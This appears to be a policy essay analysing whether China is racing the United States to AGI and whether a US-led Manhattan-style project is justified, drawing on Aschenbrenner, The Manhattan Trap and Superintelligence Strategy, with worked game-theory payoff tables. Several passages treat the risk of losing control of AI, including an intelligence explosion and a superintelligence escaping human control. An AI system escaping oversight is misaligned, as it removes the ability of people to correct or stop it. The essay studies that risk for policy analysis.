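In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explained the lack of an order. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and considered today's AI methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. When DeepSeek and Zhipu began to match Western models in 2024, the government responded by pushing companies to use AI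 more widely, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project.

Chinese policy can change quickly, so descriptions of it from 2025 may become outdated. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 the leadership has swung between promoting and controlling AI, depending on how strong it believes China's technology and economy are. If the Politburo came to believe AGI was close, it could change its priorities within months.

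Washington isn't behaving like a single-minded racer either. The Trump administration declared a race for dominance and then repeatedly loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia to ship H200s to China under certain conditions. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote *Triple Risk*, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way, though they noted that some people seemed to believe one had started.

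### Money, chips and electricity

Transformer illustrates the spending gap by comparing Zhipu, which had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market launch, with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of China's AI spending comes from large companies such as Alibaba, which promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The gap is still wide, though, because American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

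Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant total spending, the companies' figures suggest that the United States was spending more.

The Chinese government's spending on AI is easy to overstate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics among the signs that Beijing is taking an interest. The figure matches a venture fund for AI, quantum technology and other fields that officials announced in March 2025. They expected the fund to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year, partly from private investors.

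The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power. According to Transformer, a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require this, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips working together. The lack of such an effort is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but not against a race among companies with the state's approval, since the American government hasn't pooled the chips of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic either.

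Low spending might result from a lack of desire or a lack of chips. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* quotes analyst Chris McGuire as saying that total computing power is the key factor, and that China now has to make its AI chips at home instead of ordering them from TSMC in Taiwan. On the forecast Anthropic cited, Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for labs with so few advanced chips and so little capital.

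Chinese developers changed course as the controls tightened. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused these changes, but Liang's complaint about chips suggests that they did, and that at least some Chinese labs would spend more if they could buy more chips.

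The Chinese government itself seems less eager to race. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The government wanted customers for domestic chips. This policy makes more sense if China expects the competition to last for decades than if it thinks the next two years will decide the outcome.

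Electricity is the one input that China has in abundance. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly a third of the American total. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, wrongly claim that it added more than the entire American total. But China needs the power for factories, cars and air conditioning whether or not anyone builds AGI, so the construction is weak evidence of what its leaders want from AI.

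Nobody knows how much AGI would cost to build. If the American labs are right that it will take hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, China is not spending enough to build it. DeepSeek's success with R1 made the labs' estimate less certain.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar approach, four months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months. Anthropic gave a similar estimate of "at least several months" that May. The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July led people in Washington to ask again who was winning.

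Chinese labs must be trying hard to stay this close, but they may be trying to keep up rather than to be first, since following costs less. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI kept o1's methods to itself, yet every competitor could tell from the release alone that the approach worked. Some Chinese labs may also have distilled American models, which can help a lab catch up but is a poor way to overtake the model it copies. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of this and says they collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

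Benchmarks may also make Chinese labs look closer to American ones than they are, if the Chinese labs have tuned their models to do well on well-known tests. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the gap as sometimes a bit smaller and sometimes a bit larger.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese labs may matter more for American policy than China's motives. The Lowy article argues that Chinese labs are probably well placed to follow closely if American labs achieve superintelligence. A hawk could therefore concede that China isn't racing and still worry that it would have AGI within a year of the United States. A short gap also makes it harder to believe that the United States could gain lasting dominance by building AGI first.

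### Does Beijing expect a decisive advantage?

Chinese officials mostly write about AI as a technology for the whole economy. The National Development and Reform Commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. These inventions made some countries much richer than others, but none let the first country to adopt it dominate the rest permanently. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that he rarely finds in China the American story of one lab crossing a frontier and bringing in "a new era for humanity".

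The Commission plans the economy, so it would naturally think of electricity, but China's armed forces have different concerns. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that war was moving towards "intelligent warfare". Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown think tank, later examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 in Chinese military procurement records. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, or software that predicts equipment failures. The Chinese military clearly wants AI to fight better, possibly against the United States. But none of these purchases requires AGI, and wanting better drones doesn't imply a belief that AI will end the competition between great powers.

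Beijing's support for open models is stronger evidence that it doesn't expect a winner-takes-all outcome. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 models with weights anyone could download. The State Council called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" in the AI+ plan, and Xi Jinping urged China and the world to encourage open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the world's future would be foolish to let its companies give their work to American competitors. Jin and colleagues found more ordinary motives in Chinese policy documents, which link openness to attracting developers, setting technical standards and depending less on foreign technology. A country that is behind also has less to lose by sharing, so Beijing's attitude could change if a Chinese lab took the lead.

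Officials have also shown little public interest in the idea that a superintelligence might escape human control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China dismissed a week of such warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering". The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, thought Beijing was more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart. Officials who expect AI to cause unrest and unemployment may not believe in superintelligence, or they may believe in it and prefer not to frighten the public.

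### What secrecy could hide

*Triple Risk* judges that China isn't obviously racing, "at any rate in public". It also reports that neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Secrecy on that scale tends to be noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Today an analyst could look for Chinese AI researchers who stop publishing, or labs that stop releasing their best models. Officials have reportedly warned Chinese AI leaders against travelling to the United States, which might be an early sign of such secrecy. But the stated fear was that Americans would detain them or press them for confidential information, and a government would want to prevent that even without an AGI project.

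The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is a reason not to be too confident. It employed tens of thousands of people behind the front of a pharmaceutical organisation, and Western governments did not grasp its size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A data centre is at least as good a disguise. Satellites can find the building and its power supply, and analysts can estimate chip production, but neither method shows whether the chips are training an AGI or recommending videos.

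Secrecy makes no difference to the claim about companies. Several of them want AGI and have said so openly.

An order from China's party-state to build AGI could stay secret, since at first only a few officials and executives would need to know about it. The public record shows state interest in AGI and some state funding but no such order, and the government's AI+ plan supports other goals.

China isn't investing in AI on the American scale, and investment that large would be very hard to hide. China is investing less partly because it can't buy enough chips, so the lower investment is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies and leaders would choose if they had enough chips.

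The claim that Beijing expects a decisive strategic advantage from AGI has the least evidence. Xi could privately expect one, but his government encourages companies to give their models away and has told them to turn down Nvidia chips. An American official who still thinks he does should be able to say what Beijing would be doing differently if he didn't.

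## Does the case for a US-led AGI project hold up?

Some Americans have proposed a US-led AGI project, a programme run or directed by the US government to build AGI before China does. They expect that China will start racing later, even if it isn't yet, and that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy.

### Two proposals from 2024

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he describes superintelligence as the most powerful weapon people will ever have built and concludes that "the United States must win". According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he both calls for and expects a new Manhattan Project. He notes that the original project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 per cent of American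 GDP at their peaks, which would be about $100 billion a year today. He also had money at stake because, Lawfare reported, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its annual report contained 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, and the top one was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

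The Commission argued for its proposal much more briefly than Aschenbrenner did for his. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its description of the US and China as "neck and neck", but the Commission was comparing them across critical and emerging technologies in general, so the description is not evidence about AGI.

The case for a project has five premises:

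1. AGI is near.
2. It will give whoever gets it first a decisive advantage.
3. China will get it first if the United States doesn't.
4. An American lead is safer than a close race or a Chinese lead.
5. A government project can secure that lead.

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five are true. That level of confidence could still justify a project as insurance, provided the project didn't itself make a catastrophe more likely.

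### Is AGI near?

Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner reached his date by counting orders of magnitude of effective computing power. Each is a tenfold increase, which can come from more chips or better algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected both kinds of gains to continue, and models to keep getting more capable as they did.

Other researchers used to expect AGI much later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and his co-authors, cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and a few experts now say that AGI has already arrived.

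The premise that AGI is a year or two away is hard to dismiss, but it may not leave enough time for a government project. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb. If AGI is that close, companies may well build it before the government has finished moving their staff and computers to a secure site.

### Would it be decisive?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model for a decisive advantage. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to prepare its defenses, but a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then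 be as decisive as the coalition's was.

But China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not, so the comparison works only if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for every missile that gets through. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

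In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead in AI might not give a country dominance. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no great advantage over one at level 29. A state that wants dominance therefore has to get far ahead and stay there while its rivals copy its methods or steal its models. Most AI companies are at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level five could keep out the best-resourced state hackers.

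Aschenbrenner's answer is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. A country with a lead of a few months could then have much more powerful systems while its rivals' were still roughly human-level. An intelligence explosion would make such a large gap more likely, but it would also make the leading system harder for anyone to control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage.

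Even a country that could win any war might be unable to impose the safety rules Aschenbrenner wants on the rest of the world. In the 1990s the United States had no military equal, but it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later fought in Afghanistan for 20 years, and the Taliban returned to power as it withdrew. The United States held back most of its strength in those cases, and superintelligence might make force much easier to use. Still, policing every country's data centres for decades would be more like the war in Afghanistan than the 100-hour ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War.

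### Would China get it otherwise?

The argument in *Situational Awareness* does not depend on the claim that China was already racing. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought American companies had bet much more on AI than any Chinese effort had. He expected Beijing to catch up "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

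Part of this forecast looks better now than it did then. In *How did Leopold do*, a retrospective discussion of Aschenbrenner's predictions, one contributor judges that Chinese companies have become a lot more competitive, even allowing for what they gained by distilling American models, but sees "little or no evidence" of a Chinese push to scale up AI. Aschenbrenner can reply that the Party hasn't yet recognised how important AI is. He may be right, but he would need to say how long Beijing could go without such a push before it counted against his forecast.

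Theft is the weak point in the third premise. Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). If China can steal what American labs invent, a faster American programme also speeds up the Chinese one. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

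Aschenbrenner proposes locking down the labs, which makes sense whether or not anyone is racing. A government could require better security from OpenAI and Google without paying them to develop AGI faster. If better security is the main way to keep AGI from China, that supports guarding the labs more than it supports a crash programme.

An American project could also make the race story a self-fulfilling prophecy, as its critics fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rival is substantially less likely to race if the United States doesn't, because American racing would give Beijing reason to think restraint had become hopeless. They take no position on what Washington should do if China were certain to race regardless, since they consider such certainty unrealistic.

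### Would an American lead be safer?

Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously and, like Dario Amodei, wants a lead partly to buy time for safety work. He imagines that researchers might need six months for this work during an intelligence explosion, which they could take with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one.

Rivalry between American companies could still stop them from using that time. A single national project could remove this problem by putting the leading labs under one management, an advantage that critics tend to overlook.

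Faster progress has mixed effects on safety research before that point. Researchers need powerful models to study and can use them to help with the research, so slowing everything down would delay some safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less at each stage. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails.

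Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the officials in charge when the test results arrive, and an American government with a two-year lead might not want to stop development. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

He also expects an American lead to protect democracy. Like Anthropic, he fears that AI could replace the people a dictator depends on, and he adds that robotic soldiers and police would never rebel, so such a regime might last forever. This is one of the strongest points in the chapter, and it applies to any country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would also let its controllers overpower everyone else in the United States. The controllers might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services. A successful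 coup would become much easier, and a project built quickly and in secret would leave Congress and the courts little time to prevent one.

Defenders of a US-led project can reply that the United States starts with elections, independent courts and a free press. These are real advantages, but they protect people only if they can still check what the project does. An American AGI developed by several companies under public rules would be safer in this respect than one developed by a secret agency, even if it arrived later.

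### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* is the most systematic attack on a US-led AGI project, because it accepts the racers' own assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know this and care above all about survival. It then examines what would follow if the United States started such a project.

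The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

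The two-year lead that was supposed to make the project safe would also give China its strongest reason to attack. Good security has the same drawback, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

Loss of control also becomes more likely on these assumptions. The advantage is decisive only if the AI improves too suddenly for anyone to catch up, which would also leave the least time to develop methods for controlling it. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. The remaining danger they describe is the concentration of power at home, which a project would face even if it avoided the other two.

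The argument about war depends on how Beijing would react. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader, but the players weren't risking their own cities. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would come. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine either government bombing a nuclear power over computers. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make an attack much more tempting.

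Aschenbrenner saw this danger too. He wrote that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and he proposed offering China a deal once an American victory was certain. China would accept rules against spreading superintelligence, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. But Beijing would have to trust a promise that the United States could break without consequence. Its best chance to avoid that position would be to act before the deal was offered.

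### Can either side afford to hold back?

Aschenbrenner called an early safety treaty "fanciful". In his view, countries that took the dangers seriously would also understand how much they could gain by cheating. He argued that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones made no difference. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a single hidden project would be enough to make a treaty unstable.

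He describes what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the US and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

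Suppose Washington thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to Washington, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than about 11 per cent. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to give Washington that much confidence. But the threshold is this low mostly because mutual restraint is valued at 10. If it were worth only 3, Washington would need to be more than 50 per cent confident.

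Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead start from the prisoner's dilemma and adjust its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs a country still never does worse by racing, since if the other side races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore depends on mutual restraint being worth more than racing alone. They argue separately that it is, because cooperation would bring further benefits, such as shared safety research.

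Neither set of payoffs has been measured, and the disagreement is over how bad a race would be for its winner and whether outsiders could detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about detection, because the largest data centres are easy to see and inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. They admit that detection would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with less computing power or across many small sites.

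### Deterrence instead of a project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects a Manhattan Project for AI from a more hawkish position. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt of the NSCAI and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they call a race in which several powers take that risk "global Russian roulette".

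Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As *Against racing to AGI* describes it, each power would make clear that it would disable any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and with missiles as a last resort. This threat would deter every power from trying. Their plan for keeping the peace therefore relies on the same threat that Katzke and Futerman see as a reason for alarm. The three still want the United States to compete with China in chips, drones and the economy generally.

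Unlike most hawkish proposals, MAIM restrains both countries equally. It assumes that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project, and even relies on this. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that American warnings about China are only a cover for American dominance.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would last. Better algorithms may one day let a country build superintelligence without a large data centre that others can find. Well-defended projects might also become immune to hacking and sabotage, leaving missiles as the only way to stop them. A government could then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that the dangerous work was going on there. Deterrence also fails if one side doesn't know which activities the other will tolerate. Still, the arrangement could buy time for safety research and negotiation. They do not reject it,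 and they can't say whether it would carry a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers can show how these disagreements relate. Suppose a future in which the United States leads is worth 1, one in which China leads is worth *v*, and one in which people lose control of AI is worth 0.

If the United States races, there is a 20 per cent risk of losing control. If that doesn't happen, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of leading and China 20 per cent. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), or 0.64 + 0.16*v*. If the two countries coordinate, the risk falls to 10 per cent, but each then has an even chance of leading. Coordination is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), or 0.45 + 0.45*v*.

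On these figures, racing is better if *v* is below about 0.66. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be half as good as an American-led one should race, since racing comes to 0.72 and coordination to 0.675. Someone who puts *v* at 0.9 should coordinate, since racing then comes to 0.784 and coordination to 0.855.

The threshold moves a long way when one of the other figures changes:

| Change to the starting figures | Racing is better if *v* is below |
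|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Racing has a 15% risk of loss of control | 0.82 |
| Racing has a 30% risk of loss of control | 0.35 |
| Racing has a 40% risk of loss of control | 0.09 |
| Coordination has a 5% risk of loss of control | 0.52 |
| Racing gives the United States only a 60% chance of leading | 0.23 |
| Coordination gives the United States only a 30% chance of leading | 0.79 |

If racing and coordination were equally risky, racing would be better for anyone who preferred an American lead even slightly. Once the risk from racing exceeds about 44 per cent, coordination is better even for someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be as bad as losing control. Two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government can therefore disagree about racing because one is more worried about the technology. The 60 per cent row shows how theft could affect the case for a project, and the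 30 per cent row shows what would happen if China gained by cheating on an agreement.

The starting figures leave out two of the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap*. If racing also carries a 10 per cent risk of a war as bad as losing control, the threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.41. Without the war risk, if racing makes the United States less democratic, so that an American-led future after a race is worth only 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.66 to 0.21. With both changes, it is about 0.04. The comparison is somewhat biased against racing because it assumes that coordination carries neither danger.

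### Where judgements about China come in

*v* depends on what the party-state would do with a decisive lead, compared with what the United States would do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which *v* is zero because a government considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. The government thinks its own superintelligence project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, but believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the government holds back. It will therefore go ahead.

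People have disagreed about this kind of comparison before. Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" puts *v* below zero, and someone who believed it might race even at a 50 per cent risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when scientists were considering whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. For Compton, even Nazi rule was worth more than zero, because people would still be alive to overthrow it. Aschenbrenner's point about robotic police is a reason to think people might never be able to overthrow a regime that had them.

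A careful estimate of *v* would average over several possible futures. Suppose a Chinese lead has a 30 per cent chance of leading to permanent worldwide tyranny, worth 0.1, and a 70 per cent chance of leading to a richer world with Beijing as the strongest power, worth 0.8. Then *v* is 0.59, and racing is slightly better on the starting figures. If the chance of permanent tyranny is only 10 per cent, *v* rises to 0.73 and coordination is better. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to be sure which side of the threshold *v* falls on.

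Prejudice can lower the estimate. Someone who thinks Chinese people are naturally obedient will expect a Chinese tyranny to last longer, and someone who thinks they always cheat will also rate the prospects for coordination too low. Aschenbrenner is mostly careful about this in *Situational Awareness*. He usually writes about the Party, says he does not know its intentions, and cites what it has done in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. But he also imagines bioweapons that could target ethnic groups, "e.g. anybody but Han Chinese". His argument does not need this example, which makes an ethnic group the beneficiary of a genocide, and he gives no evidence that the party-state has considered such a weapon.

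Complacency about the Party raises the estimate of *v*. Someone who treats every warning about the Party as racist may leave out the camps in Xinjiang, or assume that the Chinese government would give up mass surveillance at home once it was safe from foreign rivals. Flattering the United States lowers the estimate, as prejudice against China does, because *v* compares the two countries. An American who assumes that the US government would use absolute power kindly will put *v* too low, even with a fair view of China's government.

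Most of the people who would live with the result are neither American nor Chinese. Aschenbrenner and the Commission were advising the United States, so they naturally gave most weight to American interests. A Uyghur exile in Istanbul may put *v* close to zero, while a Kenyan who has had no reason to fear either government may see little difference between them and put it at 0.9. On the starting figures, the Kenyan would prefer coordination, but would share the danger if Washington raced anyway.

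## How could hostile framing make cooperation on AI safety harder?

Coordination on AI safety requires both Washington and Beijing. Each government will hold back on AI development only if it expects the other to do the same, and critics say that hostile talk about China weakens this expectation.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the AI race narrative from the risks of an actual race. In an actual race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and conflict becomes more likely. Talk of a race can do damage even if nobody is racing yet, because it may persuade others to start. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the narrative reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and China announced its ambitions for 2030. To encourage collaboration, they also looked for other ways to describe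 the rush to develop AI.

CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also argued that the "arms race" narrative creates new risks, although CNAS generally favours competing with China. Officials could easily reduce any harm that comes from the wording by changing it, but this would leave most of the harm from the competition itself in place.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, arises because no world government protects states from one another. If one country builds missiles for its own defence, its neighbour can't be sure they are defensive and builds some too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Both end up poorer and less safe, though neither wanted a war.

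Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. AI has the second problem, since a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise.

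Analysts in Beijing who can't measure American capabilities have to rely more on what Americans say they intend. Katzke and Futerman think statements of intent like Dario Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously.

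Sarah Kreps sees the same uncertainty as a reason to go faster. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate. If she is right, getting through that period quickly could make the world more stable, but governments would also have a reason to choose their words carefully until AGI arrives.

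### When trust decides the outcome

A simple game shows how words alone could start a race. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back, with these invented payoffs:

| A country's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, with different payoffs. Each country does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone.

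If Washington thinks Beijing will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. At 70 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. If hostile rhetoric then lowers Washington's estimate to 60 per cent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Washington starts to race even though China's plans have not changed.

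Beijing's best response is then to race too, and each country gets 2 instead of 4. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes spirals like this, in which a loss of trust leads to more distrust, and warns that adversarial rhetoric could become self-fulfilling. Trust can also grow when one side's confidence encourages the other's.

The ten-point fall in trust matters only because it crosses the threshold. A fall from 95 per cent to 85, or from 40 to 30, would not change Washington's choice. With Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs, the threshold is about 11 per cent, so rhetoric would have to destroy nearly all trust before it made a difference. This is a problem for critics, because the greater the advantage they claim for mutual restraint over a race, the less trust restraint requires, and the harder it is to argue that a few hostile speeches could prevent it.

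Lower trust can also be more accurate. If Washington put the chance that Beijing would hold back at 70 per cent when it was really 60, someone who persuaded Washington to lower its estimate to 60 corrected a mistake. The critics' complaint applies to rhetoric that makes Americans trust China less than the evidence warrants, or that makes Beijing less likely to hold back.

### When trust isn't enough

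If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which friendlier language can't solve. For any *p*, racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back. Even if Washington were certain that Beijing would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

Critics of racing usually assume the first game. *Against racing to AGI*, for example, concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. Hawks usually assume the second game. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI and dominate everyone else will see a very large benefit in racing while the other side holds back, and will also expect China to cheat on any agreement.

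In the second game, the countries need verification and enforcement. No outside authority can punish a state that breaks an arms control agreement. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, states generally rely on reciprocity, so a state that cheats can expect the others to build the weapon too.

Suppose each country has an even chance of catching the other in time to start racing as well, in which case both get 2. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 on average instead of 5, and holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Holding back is once again the better choice if *p* is above two thirds. The countries still need to trust each other, but verification means that enough trust can again make holding back worthwhile. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is a third or less, no amount of trust is enough.

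The two governments would also have to agree to inspections, and hostile framing could make that harder. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance but not so much that they endanger the country they inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected AI agreements to share this problem, and judged that states would be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority. A senator who has spent years calling China an enemy will find it hard to vote to let Chinese inspectors into a data centre in Texas, even if there is good technology for protecting its secrets.

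Some cooperation needs much less trust. If American researchers share a method for keeping an AI system under human control and China gives nothing in return, the United States loses little. It may even gain, since it too would suffer if a Chinese system escaped control. *Triple Risk* suggests that joint safety research could succeed even if limits on AI development fail. The strategic case against sharing is weakest for safety research, though some safety methods also improve AI products.

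### Safety advocates in China

Hostile framing could also weaken the people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that at one meeting a Chinese participant brought up the plan's first sentence, about a race for "global dominance". The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

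The claim is plausible, because a Chinese official who proposes compulsory testing has to answer colleagues who say that the Americans will use the delay to get further ahead. American companies made a similar argument when they warned that California's safety bill would help China. But the claim comes from one unnamed participant, quoted by Sacks, who is a critic of the race story. In Sacks's account, the participant did not name any rule that the plan had blocked.

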